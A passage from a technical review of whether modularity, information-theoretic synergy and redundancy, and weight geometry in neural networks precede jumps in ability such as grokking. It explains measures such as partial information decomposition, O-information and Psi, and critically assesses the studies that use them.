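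Separation also didn't increase with ability among the six large models. OLMo-2, with 32 billion parameters, had the highest ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap, at 5.9, but met the 60% requirement on the fewest tasks, 35 of 46. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, met it on all 46 and had a ratio of 4.1. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that more modular models are more able.

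### How training data shape the modules

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, attribute modules to the training data. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they compared each neuron's average activity on four kinds of text. A neuron equally active on all four would have 25% of its activity on each. They called a neuron selective if one kind accounted for more than 60% of its activity.

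About 1% of neurons were selective when the four kinds of text were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, but none of the 939,008 neurons was selective when the kinds were groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. The models still represented the subject, since a simple probe could identify it from their internal activity more than 85% of the time.

Ablation showed the same contrast. Armstrong and colleagues switched off the 2% of neurons that most favoured one kind of text and subtracted the effect of switching off random neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.01. Removing the neurons for an academic subject reduced accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, but also reduced accuracy on other subjects by 3 to 8.

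They argue that modules form only where parts of the training data already use different tokens. Chinese text and computer code contain mostly different tokens, so training on one changes few of the parameters used for the other. Biology and physics texts share most of their vocabulary, so training on either changes largely the same parameters.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Han and colleagues, who found separate neurons for three kinds of reasoning even though many of the problems were in ordinary English. But the two studies measured different things. A neuron can be equally active on two kinds of problem but affect the answer to only one. Attribution patching would identify that neuron as specialised, while comparing activity would not. Armstrong and colleagues also used much smaller models and compared academic subjects, which are topics rather than kinds of reasoning.

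In one of their results, function does not follow the language of the text. Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K's English word problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. Switching off the English neurons had a smaller effect in all three models.

The explanation based on training data is an inference from fully trained models. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a network on the same material, using a separate set of tokens for each subject in only one of them. If modules formed only in that copy but abilities appeared at the same time in both, modularity would be a poor predictor of ability. Changing the training text could then raise or lower modularity without changing what the network can do, and a threshold from one training set would not apply to another.

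### Does modularity come before ability?

Comparing six able models with a weak one cannot show whether modules form before an ability, with it or after it. In the following invented example, the last three columns give the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them:

| Checkpoint | Test accuracy | Modules come first | Modules come with ability | Modules come afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
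| 1 | 25% (chance) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 85% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first and last rows are the same in all three cases, and comparing GPT-2 with the large models gives only those two rows. Modularity could predict the jump only in the first case. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in its size, its training data and its lack of later training to follow instructions, so modularity and ability might both result from one of these differences.

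To settle whether modularity or the jump in ability comes first, a study would need to follow individual training runs, with several seeds and closely spaced checkpoints on both sides of the jump. It would have to group the neurons using only checkpoints from before the jump, and measure modularity in a way that does not depend on correct answers. The n-cut is one such measure. Another is the method in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied to finished Qwen2.5 models. This method sorts neurons and pieces of text into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons are highly active on its texts, and it needs no list of tasks. But it always returns the number of modules the researcher chooses, so its scores would need to be compared with those from shuffled data.

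Attribution patching could also be adapted for models that do not yet choose the right answer, since the score they give it relative to other answers can already be shifting. The overlap between tasks would then have to predict the jump in performance better than this relative score does, because the score is easier to measure. Whichever measure they chose, researchers would also have to test it on new training runs, including some in which the ability never appears.

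The pretraining experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to this design, but they tracked when modules settled without testing whether the timing predicted a jump. The small Pythia models, with their ten seeds at each size, would suit that test.

Even if more modular checkpoints did precede earlier jumps in ability, counting the neurons that tasks share would not measure how those neurons work together. Two tasks can use the same neurons in different combinations, and two separate groups of neurons can carry the same information.

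## How information shared between components is measured

Researchers use information theory to find out whether two components of a network duplicate each other or work together. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A component can be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a whole layer, because the formulas use only a record of its activity.

### Entropy and mutual information

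Entropy, H, measures how uncertain we are about a quantity before we see it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values of X. Entropy is measured in bits, while loss is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

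Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H(Y | X) is the average entropy left in Y once we know X, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. If Y always matches a fair coin X, they share 1 bit. If Y matches X 90% of the time, they share 0.53 bits, and if they are independent, they share none.

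Looking only at pairs of quantities can miss a dependence among three. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates this with the exclusive-or operation. Let Y be 1 if two fair coin flips differ and 0 if they match. No two of these three quantities share any information, yet any two determine the third.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a method called partial information decomposition to separate such cases. It takes two components, X₁ and X₂, and a target, Y, such as the correct answer to a question. It then divides the information that the components carry about Y into four terms: redundancy (Red), the unique information in each component (Un₁ and Un₂), and synergy (Syn). The terms satisfy three equations:

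I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Data can supply the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations with four unknowns. Researchers close the gap by adding a rule for one of the terms. A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two components' individual contributions:

Red = min{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

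For exclusive-or, each coin alone carries no information about Y, so redundancy and both unique terms are 0. The two coins together determine Y, so synergy is 1 bit. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two copies of one coin, and Y is that coin's value, each copy carries the full bit. Redundancy is then 1 bit and the other terms are 0. The same steps give the last two rows of this table, where the coins are again independent:

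| Target Y | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Redundancy | Unique (each) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two coins differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The value of one coin, copied twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether two coins are both heads | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The full result of both coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the rule. Each coin supplies its own half of the result, so it would be natural to count 1 bit of unique information for each. The rule instead gives 1 bit of redundancy between two unrelated coins, because it compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about.

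Williams and Beer's own rule, I_min, makes finer distinctions. For each value of Y, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two components give about that value, then averages over the values. Suppose Y is equally likely to be A, B or C, and that X₁ detects only A while X₂ detects only B. The minimum-mutual-information rule gives 0.92 bits of redundancy, 0.67 bits of synergy and no unique information. I_min gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, 0.33 bits of synergy and 0.33 bits of unique information from each component. But I_min also gives one bit of redundancy for the two unrelated coins.

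*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that with three components, no rule can at once satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every term non-negative, and obey the "identity axiom", which requires two unrelated coins to have no redundancy about their joint result.

One quantity is the same under every rule. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

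A rule that raises redundancy must raise synergy by the same amount. According to Riedl and Rosas (2026) in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, the minimum-mutual-information rule gives an upper bound on redundancy. It therefore also gives an upper bound on synergy, so a positive synergy under this rule is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger when the components together carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone, as in exclusive-or, because every rule that keeps redundancy from going negative must then give a positive synergy.

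### O-information

The O-information, Ω, extends this balance between redundancy and synergy to any number of components. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, defined it for n quantities as

Ω = (n − 2) × H(all) + Σⱼ [ H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ) ]

A positive value means redundancy dominates, and a negative value means synergy dominates. The formula treats all n quantities alike, so the target is either included as one of them or left out.

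For exclusive-or, n is 3 and the three quantities together have an entropy of 2 bits. Each alone has 1 bit, and each pair has 2 bits:

Ω = 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1

For a coin and its two copies, every one of these entropies is 1 bit:

Ω = 1 × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1

The O-information of n binary variables ranges from −(n − 2) to n − 2. Only the n-variable versions of exclusive-or and copying reach the minimum and maximum, respectively.

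An O-information of 0 does not show whether the quantities in a system are independent. Six independent coins have an O-information of 0, but so does a system of six quantities in which three form an exclusive-or and the other three are copies of one coin, because the exclusive-or contributes −1 and the copies contribute +1. Riedl and Rosas therefore advise reporting a measure of total dependence alongside O-information. One such measure adds up the information that each quantity shares with all the rest. It is 0 bits for the independent coins and 6 bits for the mixed system.

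### Following information over time

A network's components change as it processes text, and information can move between them. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, extended the method to cover this. They start with the information that two components' present states carry about their next states:

I(X₁ now, X₂ now; X₁ next, X₂ next)

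At a given time, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, and it can take any of these four forms at the next step. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. Red→Red is information that both components carry at both times. Syn→Syn is information available only from the pair at both times.

This method has 15 equations for 16 terms, so it also needs a rule to set one of them. Mediano and colleagues usually set Red→Red to the smallest amount of information that either component's current state carries about either component's next state.

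They show what the extra terms add with three systems of two components, all of which start as fair coins:

| What happens at the next step | The only non-zero term |
|---|---|
| Component 2 takes component 1's value, and component 1 becomes random | Un₁→Un₂ |
| Component 1 becomes the exclusive-or of both, and component 2 becomes random | Syn→Un₁ |
| Both become random, except that whether they match stays the same | Syn→Syn |

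In each of the three systems, the two components together carry 1 bit of information about their joint future, but neither component carries any about its own future. An older measure of integration is based on the difference between these amounts, so it gives all three systems the same score, even though the first system only copies a value.

### The practical emergence score Ψ

For larger systems, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, devised a score that avoids the decomposition altogether. It needs a candidate quantity, V, that describes the whole system, such as the average position of a flock of birds:

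Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V later)

The first term measures how well V predicts its own future, and the sum adds up how well each component predicts V's future. If Ψ is positive, V has predictive information that no single component has. Each term involves only two quantities, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. The result holds under any redundancy rule.

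Researchers must calculate V from the components' current state. Otherwise, a clock unconnected to the network would pass the test, because the clock's current reading predicts its future readings and no component's state does.

A negative Ψ does not rule out synergy. Suppose three components hold two bits each. One bit is the same in all three and keeps its value from step to step. The other bits are random at every step, except that their parity (whether their sum is odd or even) stays the same. Let V consist of the shared bit and the parity. V predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 2 bits. Each component predicts the shared bit but not the parity, so the sum over the components is 3 bits and Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1. Ψ is negative because the formula subtracts the shared bit three times, even though the parity is a full bit of synergy.

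The same thing happened when Rosas and colleagues simulated a flock of ten birds, with V as the flock's centre. Ψ was positive when the birds avoided each other moderately. When they barely avoided each other, the centre moved predictably, but the flock failed the test because so many individual birds predicted the centre's position. Riedl and Rosas suggest considering a redundancy-corrected version of Ψ from *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026).

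### Emergence without a jump

Riedl and Rosas propose using these measures to judge emergence, counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Wei and colleagues instead define emergence by how performance changes as models grow.

A system can meet either definition without the other. Imagine a network that must report whether two coins differ. One component always holds the first coin's value. Another holds the second coin's value with a reliability that rises steadily during training. Accuracy then rises steadily too:

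| Reliability of the second component | Accuracy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

All the information about the answer is synergistic, but there is no jump. In another network, one component might suddenly begin to hold the complete answer while the others hold nothing relevant. Accuracy would jump from 50% to 100%, but all of the new information would be unique to that component. Synergy could still help forecast jumps, but only if networks build it up beforehand, which the definition does not guarantee.

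The criterion is also easy to meet. A two-input exclusive-or circuit meets it, though its behaviour would surprise nobody. Under the minimum-mutual-information rule, even two unrelated components can appear to have synergy. If each keeps its own random bit from one step to the next, the rule gives 1 bit of synergy about their joint future, by the same arithmetic as for the full result of two coins.

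Riedl and Rosas argue that their notion of emergence has the advantage of not depending on how one scores performance, but they acknowledge that it depends on several other choices.

### Choices that change the answer

Measured synergy depends on the choice of units. In the exclusive-or example, suppose a researcher records whether the two coins differ and the value of the second coin, instead of the value of each coin. The two recordings contain the same information as before, but the first now gives the answer by itself, so the synergistic bit has become a unique bit. A claim about synergy among a language model's attention heads therefore may not hold for its neurons or layers.

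An attention head's output is a long list of numbers, which researchers usually reduce to one. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses the magnitude of the output vector. Two outputs with the same magnitude but opposite directions therefore get the same value, even if they have opposite effects on the model's answer.

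Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured Syn→Syn and Red→Red between pairs of heads, so their target was the pair's own future activity. Riedl and Rosas's criterion instead requires information about an outcome that matters for the task. Synergy about a pair's future activity does not imply synergy about a task outcome, so researchers need further experiments, such as ablation, to connect the two.

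For a language model, one generated token is a natural time step, but one layer could also be used. The length of the step can affect the result. Rosas and colleagues predicted a macaque's wrist position from 64 electrodes on its brain and used the prediction as V. Ψ was positive for delays of up to about 0.2 seconds. At longer delays, V predicted the future barely better than individual electrodes did.

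Papers do not always make clear which redundancy rule they use. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give I_min as their rule, whereas Riedl and Rosas describe the same work as using minimum mutual information. The choice may matter less in practice than the coin examples suggest. Mediano and colleagues calculated a measure of integration for 1,053 sets of real and simulated data under two different rules, and the results had a rank correlation of 0.95. This supports comparisons between systems more than it supports claims that any one system has synergy at all.

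### Too many terms

The number of terms in the decomposition grows extremely fast as components are added, because information can be shared between groups of components as well as single ones. With three components, for example, one term measures the information available both from the first alone and from the other two together.

| Components | Terms in the decomposition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
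| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |
| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² |

Tracking information over time squares these numbers. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at about five components, while even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads.

Researchers therefore calculate only part of the decomposition. They can compute a few chosen terms, use a reduced version in which the number of terms grows only linearly with the number of components, or calculate a summary measure such as the O-information or Ψ.

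Another shortcut, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used, is to analyse small groups and average the results. The smallest GPT-2 has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable. But analysing pairs can miss synergy among larger groups. If the target is the parity of three coins, no pair of coins carries any information about it, but all three together provide 1 bit.

A fifth approach is to merge components before measuring the information they share. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) grouped 250 neurons into ten clusters by similarity. They calculated the O-information of every subset of clusters and took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. Ten clusters have only 1,013 subsets of two or more, so the search is quick. However, merging neurons hides any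 interactions within a cluster, and picking the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate synergy.

### Too little data

All these formulas use the true probabilities, but researchers must estimate them from a limited number of observations. The simplest method treats observed frequencies as probabilities, which on average overstates mutual information. The error is worst for groups of components, because they have more possible states.

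Suppose two components and a target each have ten equally likely levels, and all three are independent. With 10,000 observations, the simple method would find about 0.006 bits between each component and the target, and about 0.064 bits between the pair and the target. The minimum-mutual-information rule would count most of the pair's information as synergy, giving about 0.06 bits when the true value is zero.

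Mutual information can be estimated from much less data if activity is assumed to follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, because it then depends only on correlations. Mediano and colleagues used this assumption for their 1,053 data sets, and Clauw and colleagues used a related method that first reshapes each signal to fit a bell curve. Gaussian estimates can detect synergy when a target is the sum of two components. But in exclusive-or, the standard example of synergy, every correlation is zero, so the Gaussian estimate of the information is also zero. Newer methods, such as *DIPHINE* (2026), train neural networks to make the estimates instead.

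Researchers can check for false synergy by shuffling the recordings to break the links between components, then repeating the calculation. For activity recorded over time, Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks, which preserves most of each component's own pattern over time.

Comparing checkpoints is even harder, because a component's entropy rises if its activity becomes more varied during training, and this can look like a rise in synergy. Riedl and Rosas suggest dividing synergy by the target's entropy or comparing ranks, with a separate shuffled baseline for each condition. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. This can show which heads are relatively synergistic, but if synergy doubled in every head just before a jump, the ranks would stay the same.

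## Synergy and redundancy in trained networks

In the most complete study of synergy in language models so far, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used their ranking of attention heads to locate the synergy, then tested whether the synergistic parts affect what a model can do.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

They borrowed their design from a study of human brain scans by Luppi and colleagues, which found the most synergy in regions associated with complex thought and the most redundancy in regions that handle sensation and movement. They gave language models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another, and recorded the magnitude of every head's output over 100 generated tokens. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs and all the prompts, ranked the heads on each measure from lowest to highest,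 and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. For example, a head that ranks 90th of 100 for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70.

In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the middle layers scored highest and the first and last layers scored lowest. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the researchers recorded its experts instead of its heads. They call the middle layers the "synergistic core" and the rest the "redundant periphery".

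Ranks are relative, so even a network with hardly any synergy would have a most synergistic layer. The position of this layer is informative because it was near the middle in every family.

A separate group has since found the same result, which is useful because Mediano and Rosas, who co-wrote the original study, also helped develop the measures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded attention heads while models answered ten GSM8K questions. The middle layers were the most synergistic in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In feed-forward networks alone, the change across layers was more gradual and synergy was strongest closer to the output.

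Zhang and colleagues also examined what the middle layers represent. They used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a probe to identify the rule using one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where a second probe identified the words themselves less accurately.

Both groups analysed heads only in pairs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applied a different measure to sets of three heads in early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found every set redundant. This is consistent with a redundant periphery but does not test the middle layers.

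### How the pattern forms

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured checkpoints of Pythia-1B to find out whether the architecture alone produces the pattern. At the earliest checkpoints, high and low scores were scattered randomly across the layers. The hump in the middle formed gradually and then stabilised, so the model acquired it by learning.

This is weak evidence that the hump could predict a jump. It comes from one model, and the researchers did not compare the hump with test scores from the same checkpoints. Abilities also appear at different times, so a single hump could not predict each of them unless some further detail, such as the synergy among particular heads, changed before each jump.

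### Damaging and training the synergistic heads

To test whether the model uses the synergy in its middle layers or only produces it as a by-product, the researchers switched off heads (or experts) one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They gave the damaged model text that the intact model had written, so that early errors would not build up. In all four models tested, switching off the most synergistic heads or experts first changed the output more than switching them off in random order.

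They then added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic heads, and least when they added it to the most redundant. Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering when they removed heads from Gemma 3.

These experiments show that the heads with high scores matter, but not that synergy is the reason. Those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads they were compared with came from the whole network. If removing any middle-layer head does similar damage, the score adds nothing to knowing which layer a head is in. Comparing the high-scoring heads with less synergistic heads from the same layers would settle this.

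In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, while updating only half of its heads. They updated the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best scores on MATH. Its average score was about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half's and about 5.0 above the redundant half's. If the runs varied about equally under all three conditions, the gap between the random and redundant halves was larger than the gap between the synergistic and random halves, so the clearest result is that training only redundant heads works badly.

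Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that this training encourages memorising, and that a model can store memorised facts anywhere. But the two kinds of training also used different sets of problems, so the training method may not be the only cause of the different results.

The researchers also acknowledge that they left out the feed-forward networks, which hold many of a transformer's parameters, and measured synergy with their own short list of prompts. They had the resources only for fine-tuning, so they don't know whether concentrating updates on synergistic heads would speed up pretraining.

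### Modularity and integration are different predictors

Another result complicates the search for a structural predictor. The researchers treated the pairwise values as two networks connecting the same heads (or experts), with links weighted by synergy in one and by redundancy in the other. In every model they examined, the redundancy network was more modular, while the synergy network had higher global efficiency.

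Global efficiency measures how easily any unit can reach any other. Researchers usually calculate it by finding the shortest route between each pair of units, dividing 1 by its length, and averaging the results. Two ways of joining six units with seven links show how it can differ from modularity:

| Arrangement | Modularity (Newman's Q, best division) | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0.36 | 0.69 |
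| A hub linked to the other five units, plus two separate links among those five | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The triangles divide neatly into groups, but a signal may need three steps to cross from one group to the other. With the hub, a signal needs at most two steps to travel between any two units, but the units don't divide well into groups.

A forecaster therefore has to treat modularity and integration as separate variables, which may relate to ability in opposite ways. If reasoning depends on synergistic heads, a rise in modularity could reflect growing redundancy and be a poor predictor of reasoning ability. This might help explain why Gu and colleagues' more modular networks were less accurate late in training, though nobody has tested the explanation. Their method grouped units whose activity rose and fell together, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

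In the pruning experiments on image classifiers, dropout made networks more modular but not consistently more accurate. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) found in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* that dropout also makes networks more redundant. A network that randomly loses units during training has to keep important information in several places.

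### Networks that learn several tasks

Proca and colleagues studied very small networks with one or two hidden layers of about ten neurons. They measured the information that pairs of neurons in one layer carried about the next layer, and expressed synergy as a share of the total. Their results were consistent under two redundancy rules.

The first experiments used networks that either copied one of two inputs or computed their exclusive-or. Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones, especially for exclusive-or, which requires both inputs. Copying networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, even when the most synergistic were removed first. Dropout protected the exclusive-or networks much less against the loss of synergistic neurons.

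In a second set of experiments, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward, and the types of barrier around it showed which way led to it. Synergy rose when the agent went from a rule based on two barriers to one based on three, but not when the rule stayed the same and only the platform got longer.

The agents had not fully mastered the three-barrier rule when synergy rose, so a rise in synergy could help forecast mastery. But synergy might also rise in an agent that never masters the rule, and the researchers did not test whether agents with more synergy went on to do better.

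The third set trained networks on pairs of decision tasks, in which the network had to report which of two signals was stronger. Some pairs used the same input channel and others used different channels. The researchers either mixed the two tasks during training or taught one after the other:

| Input channels | Tasks mixed | One task after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar accuracy and synergy | Similar accuracy and synergy |
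| Different | Higher accuracy, higher synergy | Lower accuracy, lower synergy |

When the tasks used different channels, networks that learned them one after the other partly forgot the first. Synergy was therefore associated with the ability to do both tasks only when the tasks drew on different information. But the researchers measured synergy after training, when they could also measure accuracy, so the measurement described the networks' abilities but did not predict them. They also caution that much larger networks may behave differently.

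### Synergy before grokking

Clauw and colleagues looked for a signal that comes before generalisation. They trained their 250-neuron network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the problems for training and five seeds for each set-up, and followed the O-information of its clusters of neurons. With a low weight decay of 0.1, they distinguished five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
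| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

Synergy peaked early in training and rose again before the network generalised in the last phase, when its accuracy on unseen problems rose. With a weight decay of 2, the network skipped the divergence and delayed emergence phases and generalised sooner.

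An early peak in synergy has been proposed as a predictor of grokking. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had the peak and later generalised, while networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never generalised. When the initial weights were too small or too large, synergy dropped quickly and the network also failed to generalise.

The signal appeared before generalisation, but these comparisons can't show that it predicts anything a researcher couldn't already predict from the networks' settings, which differed between the successful and unsuccessful networks. A stronger test would keep the settings the same and compare seeds that generalise with seeds that don't. The early peak also doesn't indicate when generalisation will happen, since the delay after it was much longer at low weight decay. Clauw and colleagues say that the idea needs statistical tests and a wider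 variety of models.

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) explains why it is easy to find a signal that precedes grokking. In all 179 of its runs that grokked, the network memorised the training problems first, so anything that changes during memorisation also changes before grokking. The paper tested an early signal based on synchronisation rather than synergy. On average, memorisation preceded grokking by more than this signal did, and the signal's timing barely predicted when grokking occurred. Clauw and colleagues did not compare the timing of their synergy peak with that of memorisation.

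They tested whether the synergistic neurons cause generalisation. They took the neurons with high synergy during the emergence phase, set all the others to zero, and trained the smaller network that was left. At a weight decay of 2, it generalised in fewer passes through the data than the whole network. But it did not differ much from a network made of the other neurons, which weakens the case that synergy was the cause.

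### The opposite direction in a tensor network

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* that O-information moved the other way. They used tensor networks, a type of model from quantum physics that represents a huge table of numbers as a chain of small tables. One model sorted tiny pictures of dresses, sneakers and bags, and another sorted satellite measurements of vineyards, olive groves and cropland. They calculated the O-information of each model's three output scores.

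Both models began with strongly negative O-information, meaning that synergy dominated. In the clothing model, it jumped above zero around the eighth or ninth sweep (a round of updates along the chain and back), when the model began to generalise. In the satellite model, it rose around the 46th sweep but stayed negative, and the model did poorly on new data.

In both models, a small peak appeared one sweep before the jump. It signalled that the outputs were about to reorganise, but not necessarily that the model was about to generalise. Using the peak to predict generalisation would have been right for the clothing data and wrong for the satellite data.

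The clothing model is also an unusual example of grokking. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so it never memorised the training set, and its accuracy on new pictures of bags was below 10%. Redundant outputs are not a reliable sign of success either. For example, a perfect classifier for three equally common classes could give the right class a score of 1 and the others 0. The O-information of its three scores across its inputs would be about −0.42 bits, which means synergy dominates.

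The researchers also used transfer entropy, which measures how much one component's past reduces uncertainty about another's future, beyond what the second component's own past does. In the clothing model, the part that recognised sneakers developed first, and its past helped predict changes in the part that recognised dresses, most clearly two or three sweeps later. The researchers describe this as a causal influence, but they didn't intervene on either part, and a third factor could have driven both. They calculated transfer entropy from the whole training run, including the sweeps after the jump.

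The conflict with Clauw and colleagues may arise because one group analysed neurons inside a network and the other analysed the network's final scores. Either way, forecasters can't assume that the sign of O-information always means the same thing.

### The ladder of evidence

Riedl and Rosas arrange claims about synergy on a ladder with five rungs: detecting it, localising it, identifying its causal role, controlling it, and predicting something with it. They place the synergistic-core study on the first four. For the fifth they list only conjectures. Applying the same ladder to the other studies gives:

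| Study | Detection | Localisation | Causal identification | Control | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Yes | Middle layers | Ablation and noise | Reinforcement learning on chosen heads | No |
| Proca and colleagues | Yes | Individual neurons | Removal of neurons | Partly: dropout raised redundancy | No |
| Clauw and colleagues | Yes | Clusters of neurons | Weak: the remaining neurons did nearly as well | No | Proposed, but not tested on new runs |
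| Pomarico and colleagues | Yes | Output scores | No | No | No: the same peak preceded a failure |

None of the studies reaches the last rung. Clauw and colleagues come closest, although their causal evidence is weaker than that of the first two studies. The order of the rungs matters less for forecasting than for explanation. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a synergy measure could likewise be useful without any causal role, provided it worked on runs its designers had not seen.

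Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. They reason that redundant information gives training something to improve from the start, while a synergistic solution gives almost no signal until several weights are right together. They propose tracking the O-information of a network's internal states, which should switch from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. A training penalty on O-information should also delay the jump.

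They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but in that experiment synergy rose before the jump and fell as accuracy improved. If the switch happens during the jump, as they predict, it will explain grokking but won't provide advance warning of it.

Another of their conjectures, that models fail on tasks with high "synergistic depth", would be more useful to forecasters. The answer to such a task depends on considering several facts jointly. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance alone suggests walking, but the purpose of the trip means the car has to go too. If they are right, accuracy should fall as depth increases, even among tasks that people find equally hard. Before training a model, researchers could then score tasks by depth to forecast which abilities will lag behind others, though not when they will appear.

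## The geometry of the weights and of the loss surface

Measuring synergy requires choosing which components to compare, but other measures summarise a whole network in one or two numbers. Some are computed from the weights and others from the loss surface, which is the loss pictured as a height above every possible setting of the parameters. Training moves a network downhill on this surface. If the weights or the nearby surface changed shape before a jump, a forecaster could watch for that change without knowing which ability would emerge.

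### Counting neurons within a growing radius

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, built a score from the weights alone. They start as follows:

1. Sample 64 neurons from each layer.
2. Turn each connection into a distance by dividing 1 by the size of its weight, so that strongly connected neurons are close together. Longer paths add up these distances and carry a penalty for each extra connection.
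3. Starting from one neuron, count the neighbours within a radius r, and keep increasing r.
4. Find the power D for which the count grows roughly as r^D.

D is called the fractal dimension. For evenly spaced points on a line, doubling the radius doubles the count, so D is 1. On a flat grid, doubling the radius quadruples the count, so D is 2. If a neuron's connections are all about equally strong, its neighbours lie at similar distances, so the count rises sharply over a narrow range of r and D is high. A mixture of strong and weak connections spreads the neighbours out and lowers D.

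A network is "multifractal" if D varies between its neurons. To summarise the variation, Xiao and colleagues divide each neuron's count by its final count, which gives a share p(r). They raise the shares to a power q and add them up:

Z_q(r) = Σ p(r)^q

This sum grows roughly as (r/d)^τ(q), where d is the largest radius. Neurons with low dimensions dominate the sum when q is positive, and those with high dimensions dominate when q is negative. The slope α of τ(q) at each q gives the dimension of the neurons that dominate at that q. The multifractal spectrum is the curve of f(α) = qα − τ(q) against α. It peaks at α₀, the average dimension, and its width w is the difference between the highest and lowest α.

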